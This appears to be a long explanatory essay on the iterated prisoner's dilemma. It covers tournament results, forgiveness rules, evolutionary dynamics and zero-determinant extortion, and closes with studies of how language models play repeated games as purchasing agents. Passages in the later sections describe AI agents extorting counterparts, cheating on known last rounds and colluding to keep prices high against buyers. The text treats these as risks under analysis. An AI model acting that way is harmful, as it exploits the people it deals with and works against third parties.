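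The second tournament also showed that the best amount of forgiveness depends on which other programs are entered. Tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it, but it came 24th in the second. An entry called Tester defected in the first round, returned to cooperation if its counterpart retaliated, and otherwise went on to defect every other round. Because these defections were never consecutive, tit-for-two-tats never retaliated. Tester finished only 46th, but it still lowered the rankings of more forgiving programs.

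Axelrod drew four lessons for anyone in a repeated dilemma:

- **Don't be envious.** Tit-for-tat never outscored its counterpart in a single match, since it never defected more often than the other side. It won because so many of its matches went well for both.
- **Don't be the first to defect.** Unprovoked defections usually cost more in retaliation than they gained.
- **Reciprocate both cooperation and defection.** A program that was slow to retaliate invited more cheating.
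- **Don't be too clever.** Elaborate programs often misjudged their counterparts, or behaved so unpredictably that a counterpart had no reason to cooperate.

The first lesson matters for how a developer words an agent's goal. A purchasing agent told to get a better deal than the seller has a reason to cheat even when cheating costs its principal money. Telling it to earn as much as possible for its principal removes that reason.

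### What later tournaments changed

Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin held a similar contest with 19 strategies in 2012. The open-source project Axelrod-Python lists the results in its *Overview of past Tournaments*. The top three strategies by average score were all more forgiving than tit-for-tat. The winner, ZDGTFT-2, cooperated one time in eight after its counterpart cheated it and one time in four after mutual defection. Extort-2, designed to take the larger share of any gains, came second in matches won but 18th in points, which fits Axelrod's warning about envy.

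Another contest, in 2004, had 223 programs and random errors, and let competitors enter more than one program. A team from the University of Southampton won by entering dozens of programs that recognised each other from their opening moves. After two of them recognised each other, one kept cooperating while the other defected and collected 5 points a round. The pair's total was therefore 5 points a round, when mutual cooperation would have earned them 6. The team gave up total points to put a few programs at the top, because the contest ranked programs individually. This strategy requires more than one program, so the owner of many copies of an agent could use it.

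Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) posed the most serious challenge to Axelrod's fourth lesson in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. They ran a tournament of 200-round matches among 176 strategies and repeated it 50,000 times. Tit-for-tat never won. Strategies the researchers had trained with machine learning took the top 11 places. Most came from an evolutionary algorithm that kept the best performers in each of 500 generations and varied them at random. The winner, EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2, chose its move from a table of responses to the counterpart's first two moves and both players' last two. It averaged 2.96 points a round.

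The trained strategies were far more complex than tit-for-tat, but they fit Axelrod's other lessons. The best never defected first and soon retaliated when another program did. None of the top 15 strategies by points was among the top 15 by matches won. Permanent defection and another aggressive strategy tied for the most wins. The researchers had rewarded only points, so the training had no built-in preference for cooperation.

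These strategies trained against many of the same programs they later met in the tournament, an advantage that a deployed agent would lack. Their ranking also depends on which other strategies take part. In *Top Score in Axelrod Tournament* (2021), a newer strategy called prof352 scored 2.90 per round against a different field, and EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 fell to second place with 2.88.

Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, argue that tit-for-tat's success depended on the format, the scoring and the payoffs. Using the scores from the first tournament, they divided the 15 programs into three groups of five in all 756,756 possible ways, with each group's winner going on to a final. Tit-for-tat reached the final more often than any other program but won only 11% of the contests. A program by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi won 30%, and one by William Stein and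 the paper's first author, Amnon Rapoport (not Anatol Rapoport), won 25%.

The reason seems to be that both programs defected in the last two rounds. Each earned 600 points against tit-for-tat, which earned 595, and those are the totals when a program cooperates for 198 rounds and then defects twice. Compared with cooperating throughout, this gains the program nothing but lowers its rival's score by 5 points, which can decide a final between nice programs. In one final that Rapoport and colleagues describe, the Stein and Rapoport program beat tit-for-tat by a single point out of about 1,800. This part of their result therefore depends largely on the known last round, which Axelrod's second tournament removed.

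They also point out that tit-for-tat came last when they ranked the programs by matches won. A manufacturer wants pumps at a good price and gains nothing if the seller does worse, so this ranking doesn't matter here as it would in chess. Their stronger point is that different payoffs produced different winners in simulations by Kretz. A developer rarely knows an agent's real payoffs exactly. The advantage of being nice looks more secure than tit-for-tat's first place, since the eight nice programs won 99.7% of the two-stage contests.

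### How one mistake starts a feud

In most of these contests, the programs carried out and observed every move correctly. Real agents make mistakes, and tit-for-tat handles them badly. Suppose the buyer's and seller's agents both play tit-for-tat, and in round 3 a bank error cancels the buyer's payment.

| Round | Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Points (buyer, seller) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 |
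| 2 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 3 | Defects by mistake | Cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 4 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 |
| 5 | Defects | Cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 6 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 |

In round 4 the seller's agent defects in response to the missed payment, while the buyer's agent cooperates in response to the good shipment in round 3. They swap roles in round 5 and in every round after that. Each now averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3, even though the missed payment was unintended.

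Only another mistake can end the alternating retaliation. If the agent that is about to retaliate cooperates by accident, both return to cooperation. If the other agent defects by accident, both defect until the next mistake. The two accidents are equally likely, so over a very long match with rare mistakes, the pair spends a quarter of its time in mutual cooperation, half in alternating retaliation and a quarter in mutual defection. Each agent averages 2.25 points per round, the same as if both chose their moves by tossing coins.

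Mistakes matter more in longer matches. If each move has a 1% chance of going wrong, 82% of 10-round matches contain no mistakes, but a 200-round match almost certainly contains several. Even so, when Axelrod reran his first tournament with a 1% chance that a player would misread any move, tit-for-tat still came first. It got into long runs of retaliation, but many of its rivals were less forgiving and had even more trouble ending theirs.

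### Ways to forgive

Several rules fix this fault, with different trade-offs. The table shows each rule's payoff over ten rounds against a player who always defects, and what happens when two players follow the same rule and one defects by accident.

| Rule | Its total against a defector | The defector's total | After one accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 9 | 14 | Retaliation until another mistake |
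| Tit-for-two-tats | 8 | 18 | No retaliation |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 6 on average | 26 on average | Two retaliations on average |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 9 | 14 | One retaliation |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 5 | 30 | One round of mutual defection |

**Generous tit-for-tat** cooperates after its counterpart cooperates, but also forgives some defections at random. Axelrod-Python sets the probability of forgiving a defection to the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P). With the usual payoffs, these are 1/3 and 1/2, so the agent forgives one defection in three on average.

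Each limit on the forgiveness rate p makes one kind of cheating unprofitable. A counterpart that defects once gains 2 points, then loses 3 in the next round if the agent doesn't forgive. Its expected loss is 3(1 − p), which offsets the gain only if p is at most 1/3. A counterpart that always defects averages 5p + 1(1 − p) points a round, which is at most the 3 points for cooperating only if p is at most 1/2.

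The formula assumes the players will almost certainly meet again. If the probability of another round, w, is 0.9, the safe rate of forgiveness falls to about 26%. At w = 2/3 it is zero, because even tit-for-tat with no forgiveness only just deters a player from alternating between defection and cooperation.

A generous agent keeps forgiving a permanent defector, and so loses an average of a third of a point in every round after the first. In the 10-round population described above, it out-earns permanent defection only if at least 20% of its counterparts play tit-for-tat, compared with 6% for tit-for-tat itself. It must also forgive unpredictably, because if it forgave exactly every third defection, a seller could count and cheat whenever the next defection would be forgiven.

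An agent using **contrite tit-for-tat** accepts retaliation for its own defection. After the bank error in round 3, the buyer's agent would recognise its unintended defection, cooperate in round 4 while the seller retaliated, and cooperate in round 5 instead of retaliating in turn. The seller retaliates only once, and a deliberate cheat gains no more than it would against tit-for-tat.

Contrition works only if the agent that caused the problem knows that it did. Suppose instead that the pumps arrive but the buyer's warehouse system records them as missing. The buyer's agent withholds the next payment, believing this is justified. The seller's agent sees an unprovoked defection and retaliates, which the buyer's agent takes as a second defection. Neither believes it did anything wrong, so the retaliation continues. Contrition therefore suits agents that can read the same reliable records, such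 as bank notices or courier scans.

**Win-stay, lose-shift** repeats its last move if that move earned 3 or 5 points and changes it if it earned 0 or 1. The accident in round 3 earns the buyer's agent 5 points and the seller's agent 0, so in round 4 the buyer's agent defects again and the seller's agent switches to defection. Each then earns 1 point, so both return to cooperation in round 5, without needing to know who made the mistake.

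Against a permanent defector, win-stay, lose-shift alternates between cooperating, which earns it 0 points, and defecting, which earns it 1. Over ten rounds the defector collects 30 points, the same as it would have earned by cooperating throughout. If the match might end after any round, the defector does slightly better than a cooperator, because its 5-point rounds come first. With the customary payoffs, then, win-stay, lose-shift cannot deter permanent defection. It also exploits unconditional cooperators. If it defects against one by accident, it earns 5 points and keeps defecting, which few principals would want from an agent acting in their name.

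When moves can vary in size, an agent can also limit a feud by making its response slightly smaller than the provocation, as Axelrod suggests. If a seller's delivery is short by $1,000 worth of pumps and each side then answers with 80% of the last harm it suffered, the retaliations shrink to $800, $640 and $512, and the tenth is about $107. A persistent cheat still loses something each time, though less than it would under full retaliation.

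Harper and colleagues also ran their large tournament with a 5% chance that any move would flip. Tit-for-tat finished outside the top 15, and so did the simple repairs: generous tit-for-tat, contrite tit-for-tat, and win-stay, lose-shift. DBS, a program designed for noisy games that analyses its counterpart's play, won with 2.57 points a round. Two strategies trained with noise came next. DBS took six times as long to run as one of them, and with its standard settings it didn't win when only 1% of moves flipped. Spiteful tit-for-tat, a much simpler rule, came ninth. It answers a single defection like tit-for-tat but defects forever after two in a row.

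## Which strategies survive selection, and how extortion works

A tournament has a fixed list of entrants, but in a market, people can drop an agent that earns badly and copy one that earns well. The mix of strategies therefore keeps changing, and a strategy that does well today may fail once its own success has changed the mix. Evolutionary game theory, which biologists first developed to explain why animals hold back in fights, studies this process.

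### Why cooperation rises and collapses

The standard model of selection is replicator dynamics, in which strategies that earn more than average become more common:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of the population that uses strategy i, fᵢ is that strategy's average payoff against the current population, and f̄ is the average payoff of the whole population. The equation can't produce a strategy that nobody uses yet, so new strategies have to enter as mutations, which for software could mean a new product or a changed setting.

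In this example, a population of three strategies plays the 10-round matches described earlier. The table shows what the strategy in each row earns against the strategy in each column.

| | Always cooperates | Tit-for-tat | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| **Always defects** | 50 | 14 | 10 |

In a population of 90% defectors and 10% tit-for-tat players, tit-for-tat averages 11.1 points and defection 10.4, so tit-for-tat spreads. It spreads slowly at first because most of its matches are against defectors. When each makes up half the population, tit-for-tat averages 19.5 points and defection 12, and the defectors soon die out.

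If a few unconditional cooperators appear once the defectors are gone, they and the tit-for-tat players all earn 30 points in every match, so the equation leaves their shares unchanged. In a finite population, the shares still change by chance, which biologists call drift. Selection cannot correct this drift because the two strategies behave differently only when they meet a defector.

If drift has raised the share of unconditional cooperators to c, a single defector that enters the population averages 50c + 14(1 − c), which exceeds 30 once c passes 4/9, or about 44%. Beyond that point defectors spread, and the unconditional cooperators they exploit disappear. Tit-for-tat then recovers if it still makes up more than 1/17 of the population, and otherwise defection takes over.

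An unconditional cooperator doesn't harm the players it deals with, but when it replaces a tit-for-tat player, defectors are punished less often and have another player to exploit. If unconditional cooperators become common enough, they undermine the tit-for-tat players that were protecting them. A manufacturer could cause the same problem by switching off its purchasing agent's safeguards because no seller has cheated it for a year.

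Mistakes speed up the process. Two tit-for-tat players that occasionally err average 2.25 points a round in a very long match, while an unconditional cooperator paired with tit-for-tat averages almost 3 because it doesn't retaliate. Selection then favours unconditional cooperation, which no longer needs drift to spread. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, calculated the long-run result for large populations with rare mutations. The population spent almost all its time at tit-for-tat when the only other strategy was permanent defection, but almost all its time at defection when unconditional cooperation was added.

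Two years earlier, the same three researchers had reached a more hopeful result in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection* (2005). Populations cycled from defection to tit-for-tat to unconditional cooperation and back, but could spend nearly all their time at tit-for-tat. In *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2025) object that including two cooperative strategies but only one uncooperative strategy gives cooperation an unfair advantage. When they added every other rule that responds only to the counterpart's last move, such as cooperating once and then always defecting, cooperation became modestly less common in their simulations but still evolved.

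### Why no strategy is permanently safe

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, any rare alternative does worse. The alternative must earn less against the established strategy than that strategy earns against itself. If the two amounts are equal, the alternative must earn less against itself than the established strategy earns against it.

*No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* (Boyd and Lorberbaum, 1987) showed that no strategy without random moves meets this standard. Tit-for-tat, for example, is vulnerable when tit-for-two-tats and suspicious tit-for-tat arrive together as rare newcomers. Suspicious tit-for-tat defects in the first round and copies its counterpart after that. Tit-for-tat trades retaliation with it and earns 25 points in ten rounds, while tit-for-two-tats doesn't retaliate against the first defection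 and earns 27. Tit-for-two-tats also earns 30 against tit-for-tat, so it does better overall and can spread.

Constant defection is no safer. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, point out that suspicious tit-for-tat can drift into a population of defectors, because the two always defect against each other. A strategy that cooperates twice before it starts copying can then establish cooperation with the suspicious players and spread. In simulated populations of 512 and 1,024 players, with no fixed limit on strategy complexity, cooperation repeatedly rose and collapsed. They conclude that cleverer strategies can't end these cycles, and that the level of cooperation depends more on how new strategies arise.

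Mistakes can also help strategies remain stable. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that a strategy can be stable if players always have some chance of erring and the strategy is the best reply to itself after every possible history. Mistakes eventually produce every situation, so any difference between two strategies will show up in play. Tit-for-tat doesn't meet the second condition, because a player in a long relationship earns more by forgiving a counterpart's accidental defection than by retaliating.

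Evolutionary robustness is a weaker standard. A strategy is robust if a single newcomer has no better chance of taking over a population of N players than the 1/N it would have by luck. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* describes a strategy called CAPRI that bases each move on the previous three rounds and is robust in populations of any size. This is compatible with García and van Veelen's result, since a robust strategy can still be replaced through drift.

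### From tit-for-tat to win-stay, lose-shift

Even if every strategy can fall, some last much longer than others. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated populations whose strategies cooperated with various probabilities, and found that tit-for-tat helped cooperation start but did not keep its lead. According to *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, generous tit-for-tat took the lead next, and win-stay, lose-shift then replaced it. Nowak and Sigmund had not expected this last success, which they reported in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993).

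Win-stay, lose-shift exploits unconditional cooperators. This makes it unattractive to principals but also protects it from drift, because unconditional cooperators earn less than it does and so cannot accumulate.

The success of win-stay, lose-shift also depends on the payoffs. Imhof and colleagues used a simpler dilemma in which a player who cooperates gives up 1 point and the counterpart gets b points. Competing with tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperators and defectors, win-stay, lose-shift prevailed in large populations when b was above 2. It made up 96.5% of the long-run distribution at b = 2.5, but defectors made up 92% at b = 2. When a version of generous tit-for-tat that forgives a tenth of defections was added, the generous players made up 67% at b = 2.

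The threshold is the point where a permanent defector does as well against win-stay, lose-shift as two players who use that strategy do against each other. The defector exploits its opponent every other round and averages b/2, while the two win-stay, lose-shift players average b − 1 each. With the customary payoffs, both averages are 3, exactly at the threshold. A developer therefore can't choose between generosity and win-stay, lose-shift without some idea of how much cooperation is worth in the agent's actual deals.

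### How one agent can extort another

An agent may also face a counterpart that deliberately takes advantage of its ability to learn. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that one player can force a fixed linear relation between the two players' long-run average payoffs, whatever the other player does. They called the rules that do this zero-determinant strategies, after a determinant in the proof that the rule sets to zero. An extortionate strategy enforces

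own payoff − P = k × (other's payoff − P), with k greater than 1.

Suppose a seller's agent chooses k = 3. For every point the buyer earns above the mutual-defection payoff, the seller earns three points above it. The seller's agent only needs to remember the last round and cooperate with the probabilities below. The "balance" is calculated by subtracting the mutual-defection payoff of 1 from each side's payoff, then subtracting three times the buyer's result from the seller's.

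| Last round | Seller's payoff | Buyer's payoff | Balance | Chance that the seller cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only the seller cooperated | 0 | 5 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only the buyer cooperated | 5 | 0 | +7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each probability starts at 1 if the seller has just cooperated and at 0 if it has just defected, then changes by 1/26 of the balance. Over a long match, the seller's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling, so these changes must average zero, and so must the balance. This is the relation the seller wanted. The reasoning follows a proof by Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*.

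If the buyer always cooperates, the seller cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 on average. The seller then earns 41/11 points a round (about 3.73) and the buyer 21/11 (about 1.91), the figures Press and Dyson give. The buyer can't do better, because both payoffs are highest when it always cooperates. Any increase in the buyer's payoff raises the seller's by three times as much. If the buyer always defects, each side ends up with 1 point a round.

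So although unconditional cooperation is easy to exploit elsewhere, it is the most profitable reply to an extorter that will never change. A tit-for-tat buyer does worse, because tit-for-tat makes the two payoffs equal in a long match (k = 1) while the seller's strategy enforces k = 3. Both conditions hold only if each side earns 1, so the seller can't extort the buyer, but the trade collapses.

The seller's gain from extortion is limited because a higher k gives the buyer less reason to cooperate. As k grows, the seller's best possible payoff approaches 4.33 and the buyer's falls towards 1. An alternative supplier limits extortion further. If the buyer can get 2 points a round elsewhere, it should leave a seller that offers 1.91, and no seller can keep its business with k above 8/3.

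Press and Dyson simulated a player that kept making small changes to its strategy to raise its own payoff against an extorter with k = 5. In all ten runs they plotted, the extorter ended up with its maximum of 3.94 points and the learner with 1.59. A longer memory would not have helped the learner, because any strategy with a longer memory scores the same against the extorter as some strategy that remembers only one round.

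A player that realises the extorter might change its strategy can also refuse to cooperate until it gets better terms. This resembles an ultimatum game, where one side proposes a division and the other can reject it, leaving both worse off. Refusal is pointless if the extorter never reacts, but a developer may be able to make it react by giving every copy of an agent the same policy of refusing. If a seller tries to extort 10,000 copies and they all refuse, it earns 1 point a round, when fair trade would earn it 3.

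### What limits extortion

Extorters do badly against each other. If two players both insist on k = 3, each earns 1 point a round, so extortion becomes less profitable as it spreads. Hilbe and colleagues found that extortion prevailed only in small populations, of about ten players or fewer with their parameters. In such a group, a player can gain ground by reducing a rival's payoff, even if its own payoff is low. In larger groups, extorters mostly help cooperation get started. They can drift into a population of defectors, and win-stay, lose-shift can then replace them.

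Extortion does better when the two sides belong to separate populations, such as buyers and sellers, because extorters then never meet each other. Extortion lasts if the extorting side adapts more slowly. Hilbe and colleagues simulated hosts and the faster-evolving organisms that live inside them, and the hosts got more than 90% of the gains from cooperation. The hosts' slowness helped because a quicker extorter would be tempted to cheat its now fully cooperative victims, who could then adapt. By the same logic, a seller whose policy rarely changes might extort purchasing agents that learn from every order.

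Generous strategies reverse the extorter's bargain. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied zero-determinant strategies that accept the larger share of any loss:

R − own payoff = k × (R − other's payoff), with k greater than 1.

If both players are generous in this way, both get R. If the counterpart defects, the generous player loses more than the counterpart, but the counterpart still earns less than it would by cooperating. In simulated populations of 100 that began with extorters, generous strategies took over. When any strategy with a one-round memory could appear, all but very small populations spent over 100 times longer near the robust generous strategies than expected by chance.

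These strategies must not be too generous. In a large population, a generous zero-determinant strategy is robust only if its user falls short of the mutual-cooperation payoff by at most about twice as much as the counterpart does. Suppose cooperating costs 1 point and gives the counterpart 3, and an agent accepts a shortfall twice its counterpart's (k = 2). Against a permanent defector, the agent cooperates in two rounds out of seven and loses an average of 0.29 points a round. The defector earns 0.86, compared with 2 for cooperating. The strategy spreads because it does well with other cooperators, but this doesn't help a principal whose agent deals mainly with defectors. Its success is also not permanent. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* finds that other strategies can subvert generous ones and start the cycle again.

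People often resist extortion even when it costs them money. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had 60 students each play 60 rounds against one of four computer programs, two extortionate and two generous. The researchers did not tell the students their opponent was a program. In theory, each student would earn the most by always cooperating, whichever program they faced.

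The extorters outscored the students they played, but the students cooperated with them only 34% of the time, compared with 68% with the generous programs. As a result, the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. Cooperating 10% less often with the stronger extorter cost a student about 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents. Slow learning could explain some of the refusals, but the generous programs were just as complex and offered similar incentives. More than half the students also said concern for equality had influenced their decisions.

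*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) found the opposite, with people gradually giving in to extortion. An earlier version, *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015), suggests that the students in the first experiment may have had too few chances to learn. Resistance to extortion may therefore fade in long relationships. Rewards matter too, since extorters in the experiment on competitiveness mentioned above resisted their partners' attempts to discipline them when outscoring the partner brought a bonus. A developer that rewards an agent for beating its counterpart could make the agent just as stubborn.

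### When selection is a fair model of deployed AI

Replicator dynamics describe deployed agents reasonably well if many users can compare results and switch. For example, if manufacturers can see which purchasing agents save the most money, those agents will gain market share, and new products will act as mutations. Drift is then a practical risk, because while cheats are rare, an agent without safeguards performs as well as one with them and may be cheaper to run. Users could keep switching to it until cheating is profitable again.

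The evolutionary model fits badly when a few developers choose the strategies for many agents. One update can change millions of copies overnight, and a developer can keep a safeguard that has earned nothing for a year because it understands that the safeguard deters cheats. García and Traulsen distinguish explaining how cooperation emerges among selfish learners from designing an agent that can withstand counterparts built differently. Evolutionary models are better suited to the first task because they usually include only a few strategies, and a deployed agent may meet one that the model left out. García and Traulsen also note that an authority that controlled every agent's goals could simply require them to cooperate.

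Selection might even favour extortion when developers choose policies centrally for their agents. Extortion survives best in small populations, and if five developers copy whichever policy earns most relative to the others, the relevant population may be those five developers rather than their millions of agents. This is only an analogy, because developers also respond to customers, regulators and their own principles. Those pressures also matter for third parties, because the replicator equation includes only the players' payoffs. Selection by profit would therefore also spread sellers' agents that together keep prices high, even though buyers lose.

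## How language models play repeated games

Tit-for-tat and competing strategies are programs, so anyone can read how they will respond to a defection. Nobody writes such a rule for a language model, so researchers have to infer one from its behaviour. They have models play matches, ask them for a move in each possible situation, or have them write complete strategies.

Early results differed between models. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 rarely forgave a defection. Fontana and colleagues had models play 100 rounds against opponents that moved at random, and judged some older models nicer than people. According to the summary in *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026), Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 tended not to defect first and kept cooperating until the opponent's defection rate passed 30%.

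### The rules that models follow

The most direct way to find a model's rule is to ask what it would do after each possible result of a round. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) did this in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, using the usual payoffs. They called the moves L and R so that the words "cooperate" and "defect" would not influence the answer. They asked each model 50 times for an opening move and 50 times for its move after each of the four possible results. All five models cooperated after mutual cooperation. The table shows how often they cooperated in the other situations.

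| Model | First round | After being cheated | After cheating | After mutual defection | Closest known rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 0% | 2% | 42% | Win-stay, lose-shift |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | Permanent retaliation |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 0% | 54% | about 100% | Between Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 26% | 98% | 56% | Generous tit-for-tat |

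Claude Sonnet 4 followed a rule called Forgiver, which defects once after being cheated and then cooperates again. A seller that always ships scrap to a buyer using this rule gets paid for every second order. As with win-stay, lose-shift, this seller therefore does slightly better than an honest one if the relationship might end at any time. This is consistent with Pal and colleagues' calculations, in which all five rules were Nash equilibria in an endless game, but only those of GPT-4o and Llama remained so when the game had a 1% chance of stopping after each round.

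Pal and colleagues also entered the five models' rules in 15 small tournaments with different payoffs, lengths and wordings. Claude's rule won 12 of them, but its opponents were mostly cooperative, so the tournaments hardly tested its weakness against players that always cheat.

In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani of Microsoft matched language models against a much wider field of 240 classical strategies, in games that lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. They report that the models did at least as well as the best classical strategies, and that they were nice, quick to retaliate and generous.

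The paper's evidence is hard to rely on. It doesn't name the models, and it emphasises matches won, which Axelrod's tournaments showed to be a poor guide to points earned. It also compares the models with ten people when an opponent changed strategy mid-game. According to the abstract, the models adapted about as fast as people or faster, but according to the introduction, they adapted more slowly. The paper reports both average payoffs above 4 and cooperation rates of about 80%. With the customary payoffs, a player that cooperates 80% of the time can average at most 3.4, so the two figures can't describe the same rounds.

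### Short matches and known endings

A self-interested agent should cooperate less when it is unlikely to meet its counterpart again. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models do this in seven evolutionary tournaments. Most began with 24 agents, two for each of ten classical strategies and two for each of two language models. After every phase, high-scoring strategies gained copies and low-scoring ones lost them. The researchers told the models the payoffs, the history of the match and the chance that it would end after each round, and asked them to maximise their total score.

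The chance that a match ended after each round was 10%, 25% or 75%, so the continuation probability was 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25. Cooperation can be self-sustaining only if this probability is at least 1/2, which rules out the third case. Consistent with this, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 85% of moves in the longest matches, 77% in the medium ones and 2% in the shortest. GPT-4o mini cooperated in 88%, 87% and 96% of moves, respectively.

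In the shortest matches, GPT-4o mini had disappeared from the population by the third phase. Gemini ended with 16 of the 24 places and suspicious tit-for-tat with the other eight. Suspicious tit-for-tat opens with defection, and three-quarters of these matches ended after the opening move, so it usually acted like a permanent defector.

The models also had to explain every move. In a sample of these explanations, Gemini mentioned the length of the game about 95% of the time and GPT-4o mini 76%. In one explanation from the shortest matches, GPT-4o mini noted the 75% chance that the game would end, but cooperated anyway to build trust. This suggests it understood the number but gave it little weight, although a model's explanation may not reflect the real cause of its move.

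Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and under their selection rule small differences in score did not change the population. A strategy with two copies gained a third only if it scored about 12% above the average, and lost one only if it scored about 13% below. In one tournament with a 25% chance of ending after each round, the population did not change. This shows only that no strategy scored far from the average, and some may still have been better than others.

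Pal and colleagues also varied the chance that the game would end after each round, from 1% to 50%. As it rose, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 cooperated less in some situations, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama did not change their behavior. This did not hurt Llama, because it had settled on permanent retaliation, which deters cheating up to a 50% chance of ending. Claude kept using Forgiver, a strategy that was already slightly exploitable at 1%.

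Most of the models also failed to take advantage of a known last round. When Pal and colleagues told them that a game would last exactly ten rounds, four of the five cooperated throughout. GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth, so it scored 32 points against the other models instead of 30. Against a copy of itself it scored only 28, because both copies defected in the last round.

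Copies of one model are especially likely to defect against each other. Anthropic has observed identical agents all defecting at the same moment. An agent that plans to cheat a cooperator gains nothing if its counterpart has the same plan, and a company that runs the same model on both sides of a deal bears both agents' losses.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) found that newer models also differ in how they respond to a known ending. Most of the games lasted ten rounds, and the prompts stated the number of rounds. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate was 87% in the first round and stayed above 54% until round 9, then fell to zero in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of last rounds, while people in such experiments typically cooperate in 10% to 20%.

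Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, though he accepts that they may not reason backward from the end. They may also just have kept reciprocating. At its usual rates of response, Claude Opus 4.6 would cooperate 57% of the time in the next round if about 59% of its opponents had cooperated in round 9. Whatever the reason, a seller facing such a buyer could safely cheat on the last instalment, and a buyer facing Gemini 3 Pro should not pay for the last instalment in advance.

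### Differences between developers and versions

Affonso tested 25 models on 38 games, ten of which measured cooperation. Four of those ten were versions of the prisoner's dilemma, and most of the others involved contributing to or sparing a shared resource. The models cooperated at rates ranging from 1.5% to 71.5%, but performed similarly in games of coordination and competition.

| Model | Overall cooperation | After counterpart cooperated | After counterpart defected |
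|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro cooperate conditionally, playing close to tit-for-tat until the last round. GPT-5 Nano almost always defects.

A model's developer predicted cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did, but developers' models also changed a great deal over time. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, while the larger GPT-5.4 reached 48.4%. Google's rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. A manufacturer that upgrades the model behind its purchasing agent could therefore make the agent much less cooperative without changing its instructions.

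One study's findings about a developer's models may not hold in later studies. Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving of the three language models in Payne and Alloui-Cros's final tournament, cooperating 63% of the time after its opponent had cheated it, compared with 47% for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the newer studies, Claude models immediately forgave fewer than 10% of defections or none at all.

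Affonso's comparisons between large and small models are less reliable. The nine largest models played only fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, with one trial for each combination, while the others also played each other. A conditional cooperator cooperates less often when it faces more defectors, so part of the 30-point gap between Anthropic's small and large models may come from their opponents. The models that cooperated most still demanded about as much as the rest in bargaining games.

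### Generous and extortionate partners

A conditional cooperator should be able to distinguish a partner that rewards cooperation from one that extorts it. The students in Hilbe and colleagues' experiment did so, and their cooperation rate was 34 points higher with generous programs than with extortionate ones. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had five small open models play 30-round matches against the same kinds of program.

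| Model | Cooperation with generous partners minus cooperation with extorters |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +53 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | +33 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | +7 points |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | +2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −12 points |

Qwen3-8B told the programs apart better than the students did, and the DeepSeek model did so about as well. Llama 3.1 8B cooperated more with extorters, and it cooperated more often after its partner had cheated it than after both had cooperated.

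Jung and colleagues describe such behaviour as passive compliance. But cooperating is the most profitable reply to these programs because their rules never change. Qwen3-8B refused to cooperate, and both sides earned close to the mutual-defection payoff. Its refusal makes sense only if it might change an extorter's policy. Llama's behaviour can't be defended this way, because the model also cooperated less with partners that would have rewarded cooperation.

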